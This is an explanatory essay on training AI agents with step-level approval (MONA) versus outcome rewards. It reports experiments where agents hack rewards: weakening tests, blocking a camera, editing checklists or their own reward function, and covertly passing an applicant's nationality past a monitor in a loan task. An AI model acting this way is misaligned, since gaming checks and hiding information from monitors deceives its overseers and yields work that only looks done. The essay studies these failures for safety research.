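| The agent reads it | None | Choosing a next step that looks good given the result |
| The rater sees it before scoring the step that caused it | That step | Making the immediate result look good |
| Raters learn from finished episodes | Similar steps in later episodes | Whatever raters have come to associate with good endings |
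| The agent retries against a visible score | None, unless someone later trains on the best attempts | Nothing from training, though an agent that already wants a high score can search for one |

Reading a result is the safest of these uses. If an agent weakened the tests earlier, both it and its rater will see a misleading pass, and the rater will approve of submitting the program. But that approval reinforces only the decision to submit, not the step that weakened the tests.

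### Showing the rater what happened next

Farquhar and colleagues write that approval "should not depend on direct observations of the consequences of the agent's action". But when Shah, the paper's senior author, discussed the agent that books a restaurant table in the comments under the blog post, he said he would probably let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which seems to break this rule. He said that this seems safe and should prevent a lot of silly mistakes, such as the click on "Menu".

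The rule and the recommendation conflict if read literally, but the proof about incentives allows more than the rule does. In the proof's diagram, an action already affects its approval through the situation it produces, so a rater who looks exactly one situation ahead adds no new path between them. The immediate reward can also be an observed result, and in the language-model experiments the researchers didn't separate it from approval.

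Even so, letting the rater see the next situation before scoring a step can bring back a problem that short steps had solved. In the example of the crashing program, a rater who has seen the diagnostic test's result might score the test 0.88 if it names cause A and 0.81 if it names cause B. Training will then favour a test rigged to name A every time, unless the rater notices, just as it did when the test and the fix shared one score.

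One way to get most of the benefit is to let the rater use the next situation to check what the action did, without raising the score for a favorable result. The rater would check that the test ran on the right program and gave a readable answer, then give the same score for A as for B. The click on the wrong link would still get a low score, because opening the menu was a mistake rather than bad luck.

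The size of the action matters too. A click leads to another page, but a command that starts a week of automated work leads to the finished product, so seeing the "next" situation would mean seeing the outcome. Shah's advice is compatible with the purpose of the rule for the fairly weak agent he was discussing, whose actions were small, but it conflicts with that purpose for a powerful agent that takes large actions.

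### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval scores, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Where the approval comes from | What limits its safety or usefulness |
|---|---|
| The rater predicts whether the step would help the rater finish the task | The agent can learn only plans that the rater could carry out |
| The rater predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | The rater has to see why the step helps |
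| The rater asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee that a hack will pay off and not mention it |
| The rater finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward | The agent can nudge the rater into completing a hack unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the rater scores the consequences | With a perfect simulator, the incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning |
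| The agent finishes the task in reality, and its final reward determines the approval | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

In the top half of the table, someone forecasts what will happen, while in the bottom half, someone acts out the rest of the task and the approval reflects the result. The training procedure can be identical in all six cases, with each step adjusted only by its own score. We can therefore infer little about an agent's incentives from the fact that its training is myopic unless we also know how the scores were produced.

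Simulated outcomes still offer some protection. If the rater finishes the task, the agent gains nothing from setting up a hack that the rater would almost never complete. If the agent finishes the task in a simulator, training can't reward hacks that rely on something the simulator leaves out, such as a security flaw at a real bank. Farquhar and colleagues think this is better than nothing, but add that one could just as well use ordinary reinforcement learning in the simulator.

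They used the second method in their main experiments, in which the rater predicts how useful a step is. They left it to others to find out which method gives the best balance in realistic tasks.

### A loan decision with a forbidden shortcut

In Loan Application, the researchers could compare approval based on a prediction with approval based on a result. They generated applications with random ages, incomes, occupations and other details. They marked an application for acceptance if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses, then reversed 30% of these decisions at random. Finally, they made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected applicant English. Judging by cash flow therefore matches the assigned decision 70% of the time, while judging by nationality always matches it.

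The agent had to base its decision on its summary, which was supposed to leave out nationality. A frozen language model penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. The decision earned 1 point if it matched the label and lost 1 if it didn't. An agent that ignored nationality could match the label at most 70% of the time, so its average score could be at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The researchers ran MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning with five random seeds each. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, while the ordinary agent scored well above it. Yet the monitor's average penalty for either agent's summaries stayed below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply and the MONA agent's didn't, so the ordinary agent had learned to pass nationality to its second step in a form that the monitor didn't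 detect.

In one experiment, the researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still avoided mentioning nationality openly and passed it on covertly. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention it before training. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that outcome credit taught the agent to use nationality, but weak evidence that the penalty taught it to hide this.

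For the comparison, the researchers changed how summaries were approved. A frozen model read each summary and made a loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the summary's approval. Training remained myopic, so the summary got no credit for the agent's own later decision. But the hack returned, and changing the applicant's nationality again changed the decisions, because the agent had learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen model.

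Another test helps explain why freezing the model that makes the decision wasn't enough. The researchers gave a frozen model the summaries written by the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. With summaries from early in training, the frozen model's decisions earned much of the reward that the agent's own decisions did, so the first version of the hack needed little cooperation between the agent's two steps. Later, training produced a version that worked better with the agent's own second step and worse with the frozen model. Freezing the second step can block that later version, but the agent can still exploit the way an ordinary reader reacts.

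### Raters who learn from finished episodes

Designers can't stop raters from learning from results, and wouldn't want to, because raters get much of their foresight from seeing how earlier plans turned out. The danger is that raters will judge those plans by a faulty score.

Camera Dropbox, the grid world where an agent can block a camera and push in two boxes instead of one, is simple enough to show how this could go wrong. It has a 4 × 4 grid and allows at most 50 moves. The measured reward counts both boxes, but Farquhar and colleagues evaluated the agent with a separate score that adds 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second. They based approval on a policy that was optimal for this score.

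Now suppose that approval comes from a model that learns to predict the measured reward from finished episodes, and that designers update it after each round of training:

$$r^{A}_{k+1}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[V_k(s')\mid s,a\big]$$

Here *s′* is the situation that follows action *a*, and *V<sub>k</sub>*(*s′*) is the average measured reward that the agent from round *k* went on to earn from there. At first, the agent may block the camera only by accident and then push in both boxes. The rating model learns that a blocked camera leads to a high reward, so in the next round it gives a higher score to the move that completes the block. In the round after that, it also gives a higher score to the move before that one. Credit for the hack moves back about one step per round, even though no update passes a later score back to an earlier step.

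Repeating these updates is policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning. If the values are exact, each round produces an agent at least as good as the one whose play determined the approval, as with the amateur Go player. The new agent's play then determines the approval for the next round, so the agent keeps improving until it has the best policy for the measured reward, which in Camera Dropbox involves blocking the camera.

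People who review finished episodes can do better, because they may notice the blocked camera and mark the episode down. But if they see only that programs pass more tests after an agent "tidied" the test suite, they may conclude that tidying is good practice and approve of it from then on. To prevent this, designers could teach raters using results from tests the agent couldn't change.

A reader of the blog post suggested having a trusted, weaker model judge a stronger model's ideas while learning over time which ideas worked. One reply was that if training teaches the weaker model to solve the task, it will learn to accept all the stronger model's advice and stop constraining it. The reader answered that the weaker model could receive only a little of this training. Another reply was that this would be safer than a lot of training, but "not a lot safer", and it expressed hope for a reason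 to trust the evaluator that didn't depend on the amount of training.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* tests approval learned from recorded behaviour. Two simple classifiers were trained on moves sampled from episodes. One predicted whether the agent would do the task as intended, the other predicted whether it would hack, and the approval score was the first probability minus the second. The best version never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. With the original, exact approval, the agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time and never hacked, while ordinary reinforcement learning hacked 91.5% of the time. The figures for exact approval and ordinary reinforcement learning come from data the MONA team had released, not from new training runs.

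The absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The best version trained for 1,536 moves, about 31 full-length episodes, whereas the original experiments used around a million. Most results also come from a single random seed, and, as the paper acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The classifiers' training data also identified which episodes contained the hack, information that real raters may lack. A harder test would train the classifiers on the measured reward alone, where blocking the camera looks like success.

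### The case for hindsight

A rater who never sees results has to rely on expectations, which the agent can influence. If a shopping assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the customer will be pleased with the assistant until the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that asking for ratings right after a conversation rewards assistants for raising false hopes. They propose simulating what happens next and showing the rater the simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

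Small Llama models were trained to advise simulated customers. The assistant could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger Llama model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and rated the assistant. When it gave ratings immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the customers' purchases fell. When it gave them after seeing the simulated outcomes, both rose.

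The researchers then tested the trained assistants on 200 people. They scored buying a product that failed the buyer's requirement as −1, buying nothing as 0, and any other purchase as the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. People advised by the hindsight-trained assistant averaged 0.43, compared with −0.16 for the assistant trained on immediate ratings, and their rate of regret was 23% instead of 64%. Yet satisfaction before anyone learned the outcome was almost the same, at 3.69 and 3.74 out of 5, so these people's immediate ratings gave little indication of which assistant was better.

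Hindsight training improved honesty about products much more clearly than it reduced sycophancy. On the TrustLLM benchmark, where a lower score means less sycophancy, the original model scored 0.685, the hindsight-trained model 0.667, and the model trained on immediate ratings 0.700.

Liang and colleagues don't think the simulation has to be accurate for this to work. The model that simulates the outcome doesn't need access to what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant can't make the outcome look better by describing it favourably. The assistant's words still affect what the customer buys, as they should, but they don't affect whether the simulated television has 8K resolution.

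Farquhar and colleagues reply that flattery is reward hacking within a single step, and that hindsight makes hacking over several steps possible. They would keep approval based on foresight and deal with flattery in other ways, such as giving raters better help to judge the agent's work.

The two sets of results are compatible. In the shopping task, the outcome score measured what the designers cared about, and the assistant's work ended once the customer bought something. In Loan Application, the score rewarded agreement with biased labels, and the summary could influence the model that acted next. Hindsight therefore seems well suited to judging a single piece of advice whose result is easy to verify. It is riskier for judging one hour of a week-long coding project, where a good result may depend on something the agent rigged earlier. Avoiding hindsight also has a drawback, since the shopping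 experiments show that a rater who relies on foresight may reward false claims.

### Retrying against a visible score

An agent can also try to raise a score that never affects its training. Suppose the repair agent can run the graded tests as often as it likes and see the percentage passed each time. No step gets credit for the final percentage, but an agent trying to raise it will keep only the changes that do so, including any that exploit a fault in the tests.

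*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) showed this in an early experiment with essays. GPT-3.5 repeatedly revised an essay in response to comments and scores from a language model judge. The judge's scores rose, while human experts' ratings stagnated or fell. The effect was weaker with GPT-4.

With GPT-3.5, the effect was also smaller when the judge and the author saw different amounts of the history. This is a problem for step approval, because a rater needs the history to tell whether a step makes sense. Designers could add a second rater who sees only the finished work, to check the one who has followed every revision.

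*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) found that retrying can also lead models to hacks they almost never attempt at first. In one task, a model could get a high reward only by editing a checklist to claim work it hadn't done. After each failure, the model saw its reward, reflected on how to improve and tried again, with all earlier attempts in its context. GPT-4o-mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of runs with retries. For other models, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97%.

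Extra attempts alone can't explain the result for GPT-4o-mini. If a hack never occurs in 10,000 attempts, its true rate is probably below 0.03%, so ten independent attempts would produce it less than 0.3% of the time. Seeing the reward and reflecting on it must have changed what the model tried.

More capable models hacked more often in this task, whereas GPT-4 had hacked less than GPT-3.5 when revising essays. One likely reason is that a better writer can satisfy a judge by improving the essay, but even a highly skilled agent could not have completed the checklist honestly. The tasks show that models can find such hacks without any change to their weights. However, they provide little evidence of how often this would happen in work that an agent can do honestly, and the models tested date from 2024.

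Retries become outcome reward again if designers train on the attempts that scored best. McKee-Reid and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini on a series of tasks that could be gamed. In two of three runs, the resulting model occasionally edited its own reward function in a final task it hadn't trained on. This never happened in the three runs trained on single attempts, but two of those ended early, which limits the comparison.

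Outcome reward can return even if nobody changes the weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes revisions within one conversation from changes to a prompt or set of notes that a system will use again. A bad instruction in a reused prompt can spoil a whole class of later answers instead of just one. Wahi reports one case in which a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that matched a judge's standard from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. If an approval-trained agent keeps the notes from its highest-scoring episodes, it can accumulate tricks of this kind in text. People can at least read the notes and restore an earlier version, although a small change in wording can have effects that are hard to predict.

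Retrying is also relevant to an older objection to myopic training. Farquhar and colleagues credit Richard Ngo's essay *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020) with raising the risk that a model learns to optimise within its own context. Their blog post describes an agent that reasons about its goals and picks a single step that commits its later selves to pursuing them. Myopic training gives the agent no incentive to do this, but a model's goals can differ from its reward, and agents that do well in training might also tend to plan this way. Farquhar and colleagues consider the concern reasonable but don't think this will necessarily happen.

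The checklist experiment supports part of the objection, since the models searched for a higher reward while their weights stayed fixed. It doesn't show that step approval would create this tendency, because the models had been trained in other ways and the prompts asked them to improve their reward. But developers would probably start approval training from models like these, which could already have the tendency.

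Whether approval would remove this habit depends on the rater. In a version of Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues began with an agent that always blocked the camera. Using exact approval, MONA removed the habit about as quickly as it taught a new agent the task. But a rater who can't tell that a retry exploits the tests may score it as highly as an honest repair, or higher, in which case the habit will survive. Designers can reduce the incentive to exploit the tests by showing the agent error messages from one set and keeping the graded set out of its reach.

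## Planning ability that still depends on outcomes

An agent whose rewards never depend on later results relies on its rater to tell good plans from bad ones. If the rater misjudges a plan, the agent learns the same mistake and repeats it in every episode. Some of these mistakes do little harm, and the agent can discover others by trying a plan on a small scale. The rest are the real disadvantage of not rewarding steps for their later results, and estimates of how serious it is range from modest to unlimited.

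### How rating errors add up

An agent whose scores are all within ε of the true values loses at most 2ε*T* over *T* steps. To see why, let *Q\**(*h*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* after history *h* and playing perfectly from then on, and let *R*(*h*, *a*) be the score the agent gets for it, including any immediate reward. If the agent picks *a* when the best action was *a\**, then

$$Q^*(h,a)\ \ge\ R(h,a)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ R(h,a^*)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ Q^*(h,a^*)-2\varepsilon$$

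The middle inequality holds because the agent picks the action with the highest score. A single choice can therefore lose up to 2ε, with up to ε from the rater overrating the chosen action and up to ε from underrating the best one.

To get the loss over a whole episode, let *V\**(*h*) be the value of the best action after history *h*. Each choice lowers the best result the agent can still expect by *V\**(*h*) − *Q\**(*h*, *a*), and these reductions add up to the gap between perfect play and what the agent achieves on average:

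$$V^*(h_1)-V^{\pi}(h_1)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V^*(h_t)-Q^*(h_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\ \le\ 2\varepsilon T$$

The loss can come close to this limit. If an agent writes a manual with 20 independent chapters, and its rater prefers a style that makes each chapter worse by just under 2ε, the agent loses almost 2ε twenty times. But the agent loses nothing on a step where the best action is better than every alternative by more than 2ε, because the rater's errors are then too small to change which action scores highest. Longer steps lower the limit if the rater can judge them equally well. Dividing 100 actions into ten steps instead of a hundred lowers it from 200ε to 20ε.

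Observations don't shrink ε. When the rater's beliefs about a hidden feature θ match the evidence, the error in a score is

$$R(h,a)-Q(h,a)=\sum_{\theta}p(\theta\mid h)\big[\hat Q(\theta,h,a)-Q(\theta,h,a)\big]$$

An observation changes the probabilities of the possible situations, but not the rater's opinion of how well each plan would work in them. It can even lead the rater to approve a worse plan. Suppose plan A works 60% of the time and plan B 50%, whether the customers are firms or households, and each kind of customer is equally likely. The rater is right about B but thinks A works 75% of the time with firms and 45% with households. Without a survey, the two mistakes cancel and the rater approves A. If a survey shows that the customers are households, the rater approves B, even though A is still more likely to work.

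This rater would approve a free survey because, by the rater's figures, the survey raises the chance of success from 60% to 62.5%, but it actually lowers the chance to 55%. More information helps an agent only to the extent that its rater knows how to use it.

### One round better than the expert

A less demanding standard than perfect play is whether an approval-trained agent can beat the person who rates it. As with the amateur Go player, the agent does at least as well as an expert if each move's approval equals the true expected result when that expert takes over after the move, because the expert's own move is always one of the options.

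Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a "1-step improvement" over the expert, and imitation as a "0-step" one. The improvement stops there because each move is scored as if the expert will make the remaining moves. Suppose the usual opening wins half of the expert's games. An unusual opening wins 90% if the player follows it with a certain surprising move, but the expert would miss that move and win only 20%. The approval for the unusual opening is 0.2, so the agent never plays it. The agent would find the surprising move if it reached that position, since the move scores 0.9.

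The same example shows exactly what outcome credit adds. Let *A*<sub>μ</sub> be the advantage of a move, meaning how much better it is than the choice of the expert μ, with the expert playing on afterwards. The difference between the agent's results and the expert's is then

$$V^{\pi}(s_1)-V^{\mu}(s_1)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_{\mu}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The unusual opening has an advantage of −0.3 and the surprising move +0.7, for a total of +0.4. An agent trained to maximise the sum learns to play the opening despite its early loss. Myopic training maximises each term separately, so the agent learns to avoid the opening. Given the same scores, maximising the sum leads to the best possible play, while myopic training leads to one round of improvement.

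A second round would fix this case if approval were based on the new agent's own prospects, because the unusual opening would then score 0.9. A plan that depends on several moves the expert would miss can need another round for each one. But repeating rounds based on measured results is policy iteration, which brings back outcome reward.

Raters can sometimes do the extra rounds in their heads. A player who imagines replies to the unusual opening may notice the surprising move and raise the score without anyone playing a game. Filan suggested giving an amateur Go player some ability to look ahead, and Lindner suggested having a team of experts debate a move. This works in Go because the rules determine what follows from a move, but nobody can calculate how customers will respond to a new kind of product.

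Rating errors also weaken the theorem. If the approval misstates the expert's prospects by up to ε, the theorem guarantees only that the agent's result will be no more than 2ε*T* below the expert's. In a Go game of about 200 moves, each player makes about 100. Errors of one percentage point per move would then allow a loss of 200 percentage points, so the theorem wouldn't guarantee that the agent wins a game. Keeping the possible loss below 10 points would require errors below 0.05 points. A real agent would probably do much better than these worst cases, but the proof doesn't establish that.

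### Letting real rewards do part of the planning

Designers don't have to choose between fully myopic training and full outcome credit. Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise in which training counts the rewards of the next *M* steps and relies on approval for everything later:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^{I}(s_j,\pi(s_j))+r^{A}(s_{i+M+1},\pi(s_{i+M+1}))\Big]$$

Lowering the discount factor γ would also make an agent more short-sighted, but the weight on rewards would fall gradually with delay, so distant rewards would keep some influence. Here, nearby rewards count almost fully, and the objective excludes rewards beyond the horizon.

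In Camera Dropbox, noisier approval called for a longer horizon, but a long enough horizon brought back the trick of blocking the camera.

Both effects occur because pushing a box into the hole earns 1 point whatever the rater thinks. Once that point falls within the horizon, it can outweigh a bad approval score. The second box also earns a point, so training rewards the whole trick just as readily once it fits within the horizon.

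A safe range of horizons exists in between because the honest solution takes fewer moves than the trick. In many tasks, the trick takes fewer. Honestly repairing a large program might take fifty steps, while weakening the tests and submitting takes two. Any horizon long enough to reward the honest repair would also reward the cheat, so no horizon would make the agent both competent and safe. In such tasks, the rater has to supply the foresight the agent lacks.

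The compromise is also harder to analyse than fully myopic training. When training optimises over more than one step, later rewards change how the agent will act at later steps, which changes which action looks best now. Farquhar and colleagues call this effect hard to predict, though they think it is probably more benign than directly optimising for the distant future.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* attributes the poor performance of its best agent with learned approval to too little optimisation. It concludes that the main engineering problem is now to build learned approval that has enough foresight and doesn't bring the hacking back.

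### What is left for outcomes to teach

The value of some plans becomes clear only after the episode has ended. An agent might have to choose between two database designs, one of which becomes slow after two years of growth, and it may have no way to discover this with a test it can run in a week. Training on outcomes would hardly do better, since it would have to wait two years for each reward and would need many of them. If old records show how such designs aged, a rater can read them too. Approval-only training therefore loses little here by giving up outcome credit.

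The loss is larger when results arrive quickly but the differences between plans are small. To compare two success rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the usual formula for the number of trials per plan is

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The constant 7.84 comes from the common standards that a test should detect a real difference 80% of the time and, when there is no difference, report one only 5% of the time.

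| True success rates | Trials needed per plan | Chance that 100 trials of each favour the better plan |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | about 90 | over 99% |
| 50% and 60% | about 380 | about 92% |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,600 | about 76% |
| 50% and 51% | about 39,000 | about 56% |

A rater who has watched a few dozen attempts can't know that one plan works 55% of the time and the other 50%, but an agent trained on outcomes over a million episodes can learn to favour the better plan without anybody noticing. Small advantages also accumulate. If an agent makes 100 independent decisions and a slightly better choice at each adds 0.005 to the result, the better choices add 0.5 in total.

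Other plans are hard to judge even when all the facts are visible. The standard example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Byrnes quotes a remark that expert players' teachers would have slapped their wrists for making moves in AlphaGo's style. Filan doubts that move 37 is a clear example. When Lee returned to the board, he thought hard about the move, and the commentators found it unusual but seemed to begin to understand it. Filan thinks a top player of the time might have rated it highly, though a strong amateur wouldn't have. Lindner replied that an agent trained on good approval would still miss some exceptional moves but might play at a significantly superhuman level without them.

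Approval can teach some skills that nobody can put into words, because training needs only a score for each step. An editor who can't explain why one paragraph is better than another can still score the better one higher. Approval is harder to use when people can't judge the individual steps either. An onlooker can't tell which of a cyclist's many small corrections were good, but can see whether the cyclist fell off. For skills like this, designers can make each step long enough to include the result, such as a whole lap. That stops working when the result comes only after a stretch of activity too long or too dangerous to leave unrated, as it might in a negotiation that lasts for months.

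### Trying a plan on a small scale

Like the trial of cold emails, a pilot lets an agent compare plans by measuring their results instead of predicting them. Suppose an agent that answers customers' questions has two ways of explaining a refund, and nobody knows which is clearer. It can try each on 100 customers, count how many questions each resolves, and use the better one for the next 10,000.

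Pilots are more useful than the formula for trials suggests, as the last column of the table shows. With true rates of 50% and 55%, 100 trials of each plan rarely prove which is better, but the better plan comes out ahead about three times in four. The agent has to choose one of the plans anyway, and choosing the one that did better in the pilot is much better than guessing.

A pilot becomes less reliable when the agent tries many plans and keeps the one that did best. If 20 plans each work exactly half the time and the agent tries each 100 times, the best will appear to work about 59% of the time. A rater who trusts this figure will approve a plan that is no better than the others. Testing that plan again on new customers corrects the error and takes only another 100 trials.

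More serious limits come from the plans themselves. A price cut may succeed in one town because competitors ignore it, then fail nationally when they respond. Some plans can't be tried on a small scale, and some can't be undone. A pilot may also measure an early result, such as whether a customer stops asking, instead of what matters, such as whether the customer stays.

An agent that handles a single refund per episode could never run the pilot at all.

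### Results that become common knowledge

Someone can run the comparison once for everybody. Suppose a company gives each of the two explanations to 1,600 customers, finds that one resolves 5% more questions, and publishes the result. Raters who have read the study then approve the better explanation in every later episode, and the agent can look the study up too. The study gives them knowledge for planning that a single rater would have lacked, although no step earned credit for its consequences.

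Basing approval on a study is safer than outcome credit in one respect. A study compares plans that someone described in advance, and raters then approve the plans they read about. Outcome credit also strengthens anything else that happened to raise the score, including tricks that nobody described. But this protection depends on how the study measures success. If the company counts a question as resolved whenever the customer gives up, raters will learn to approve explanations that exhaust people.

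Studies also require too many trials to replace everything that outcomes can teach. Testing two plans in each of 1,000 kinds of situation would take about 3.2 million trials at the rate above, and somebody would have to decide beforehand which situations to treat as the same kind. A network trained on outcomes generalizes from one situation to similar ones without anyone defining the similarity, so it can learn thousands of small adjustments that no researcher would have thought to test.

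Nobody could study every position in Go, but human players learned new openings from programs trained on wins and losses, and a rater who knows those openings can approve them. People can therefore train one system on outcomes in a setting where the score is trustworthy, study what it discovered, and use their improved judgement to train another system. How much of the discovery reaches the second system depends on how much of it people understand.

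### Problems where no observation helps

Mathematics problems show what a solver can learn from outcomes when no facts are hidden. Each problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a solver without a computer to consult has nothing to observe, and the only difficulty is working out what follows from the question.

Early comparisons of feedback on steps with feedback on outcomes favoured steps or found little difference. Uesato and colleagues (2022) trained models on school word problems and found that feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as feedback on the reasoning steps, with less human work. To get correct reasoning, they needed feedback on the steps or a model that imitated it. Their best system made reasoning errors in 3.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 14.0% for the previous best.

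Lightman and colleagues (2023) used harder problems, from the MATH benchmark. They trained two models to judge solutions, one on people's ratings of each step and the other on whether the final answer was right, then had each pick the best of many solutions. The model trained on step ratings picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on final answers. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, which presents this work, calls the result a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, but says nobody knows how far the result extends beyond mathematics. The experiment used the step ratings only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

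Training on outcomes then advanced. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the model R1-Zero, which was rewarded only for correct answers and for the format of its responses. On a 2024 American competition, the model's share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. It learned to write longer solutions and recheck its work, although no one rated those habits.

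The researchers had also tried scoring steps, which they list among their unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether an intermediate step was right. Automatic ratings weren't good enough, human ratings didn't scale, and using a model to supply the ratings led to reward hacking. This is evidence that judging steps at scale is difficult, but only weak evidence about what careful raters could teach, since the researchers report no controlled comparison and didn't test myopic training.

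*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a later system from the same company that again relied on judgement. A model was trained to grade complete proofs, and its grades then served as the reward for a model that wrote proofs. The system reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Grades from a good enough judge can therefore teach very demanding reasoning. But a finished proof contains everything the judge needs to grade it, whereas someone rating a half-finished project also has to predict how the rest will go.

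Theory also helps explain why outcome training succeeds. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, learning from only the total score is statistically no harder than learning from a correct score for each step, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. Such factors can be large in practice. For 100 steps, a factor equal to the square of the number of steps would be 10,000.

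The theorem removes one possible argument for step scores, that outcomes are hopelessly uninformative about which steps mattered. It assumes the step scores are right, so it doesn't cover what happens when they are wrong. It also doesn't cover myopic training. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also show that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an ideal step score. As the example of the unusual opening showed, this holds when training adds the scores up but not when it considers each score alone.

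Designers can use both methods. A solution that a model writes without any response from its environment counts as a single step in MONA, however long it is. Lindner told Filan that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback is in a sense already MONA, because developers typically optimise one response at a time. Designers could first train a model to reason by rewarding outcomes on short problems with reliable answers. They could then use approval to train it on long tasks in which it acts on the world, and it would start those tasks with planning skills that its rater didn't have to teach.

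It is unclear how well those skills carry over to an unfamiliar business or laboratory, and this kind of training also has risks. Lindner pointed out that a model rewarded only for its final answer might learn to write strange things in its reasoning because they help it reach the answer. Also scoring how the reasoning looks could hide this behaviour without removing it.

### How large the loss is

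In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Byrnes describes the loss of capability as "potentially infinite", meaning that an advanced AI trained this way might accomplish nothing significant. He compares such an AI to a worker who believes, before sending any email, that the world will end when they press Send and that their boss will then judge the email at the gates of heaven. The world doesn't end, but the worker believes the same about the next email. Real employees, even lazy or corrupt ones, care a little about the reply, if only because they will see their boss again next week.

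The image describes the incentives accurately but makes the agent sound more helpless than it is. The agent reads the reply before writing the next email, and can use it without having cared about getting it. But the agent needs a boss who can see in advance why the email is worth sending, which was the difficulty with the question to the bolt supplier. Byrnes adds that an AI trained this way will never act on an understanding of the world that its supervisor lacks, and that thorough, AI-assisted audits reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

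Byrnes's estimate assumes that future AI systems will learn a model of the world, learn to estimate how promising each situation is, and learn to act on those estimates, much as a brain does within a lifetime. Such a system would have to get most of its skill at getting things done from the training signal, so a signal that reflects only what auditors can recognise would severely limit it. A language model has already picked up many ways of planning and finding things out from human writing, and approval mainly has to favour the better ones. Byrnes warns that his view might not apply to language models, and worries that his complaints may have good answers he didn't find. He also allows that, for the systems that existed when he wrote, training on approval might have caused no loss of capability, or even a gain.

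Nobody challenged his estimate in the comments, but one reader made a related point about the assumption. The reader wrote that similar-looking plans to supervise an AI's proposals might go very differently depending on where the AI's intelligence comes from.

The MONA researchers mainly reply that judging a proposal is easier than producing one. Lindner told Filan that this makes him generally optimistic, and that raters who are much better researchers than he is could take an agent even further. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues add that an agent may work faster and at a larger scale than people can, and may invent strategies and explain to people why they would work. None of them claims that approval can match outcome training at its best. Lindner's goal is an agent good enough to provide many of the benefits, for example by automating AI safety research.

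How far judgement can lift an agent above its rater depends on how large the rater's errors are compared with the differences between proposals. Suppose the quality of proposals follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ<sub>q</sub>, and the rater's errors follow an independent one with standard deviation σ<sub>e</sub>. If the rater picks the highest-scoring of *n* proposals, its true quality exceeds the average by

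$$m_n\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

where *m<sub>n</sub>* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard bell curve, about 3.24 for 1,000 proposals. A perfect rater would gain 3.24 standard deviations of quality. A rater whose errors are as large as the real differences still gains 2.3, and one whose errors are three times as large gains 1.0. With errors ten times as large, the gain falls to 0.3.

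Lindner's experience with students' proposals suggests a rater near the top of this range, while Byrnes's auditor, who faces a thousand plausible questions about an aeroplane design, is near the bottom. Lindner and Byrnes can both be right about their own cases. The model also favours the rater by assuming that errors are unrelated to the proposals. Training rewards whatever scores well, so an agent may gradually learn to produce the proposals that its rater overrates.

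Whether companies use MONA is poor evidence of whether it can produce capable agents. A commenter on the blog post asked why companies weren't already using the method if it could. Shah replied that he didn't believe any AI laboratory was so competent that he couldn't suggest improvements. His more direct reason was that MONA usually lowers the measured reward, and in early 2025 he saw too little serious reward hacking to justify that.

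The experiments don't settle the question, because they measured performance in tasks designed to reward cheating. Filan said he would know more with another 50 examples. Lindner thinks a project only to compare kinds of approval would be difficult. He would choose a realistic task, try to build the best possible agent for it, and find out along the way which kind of approval works.
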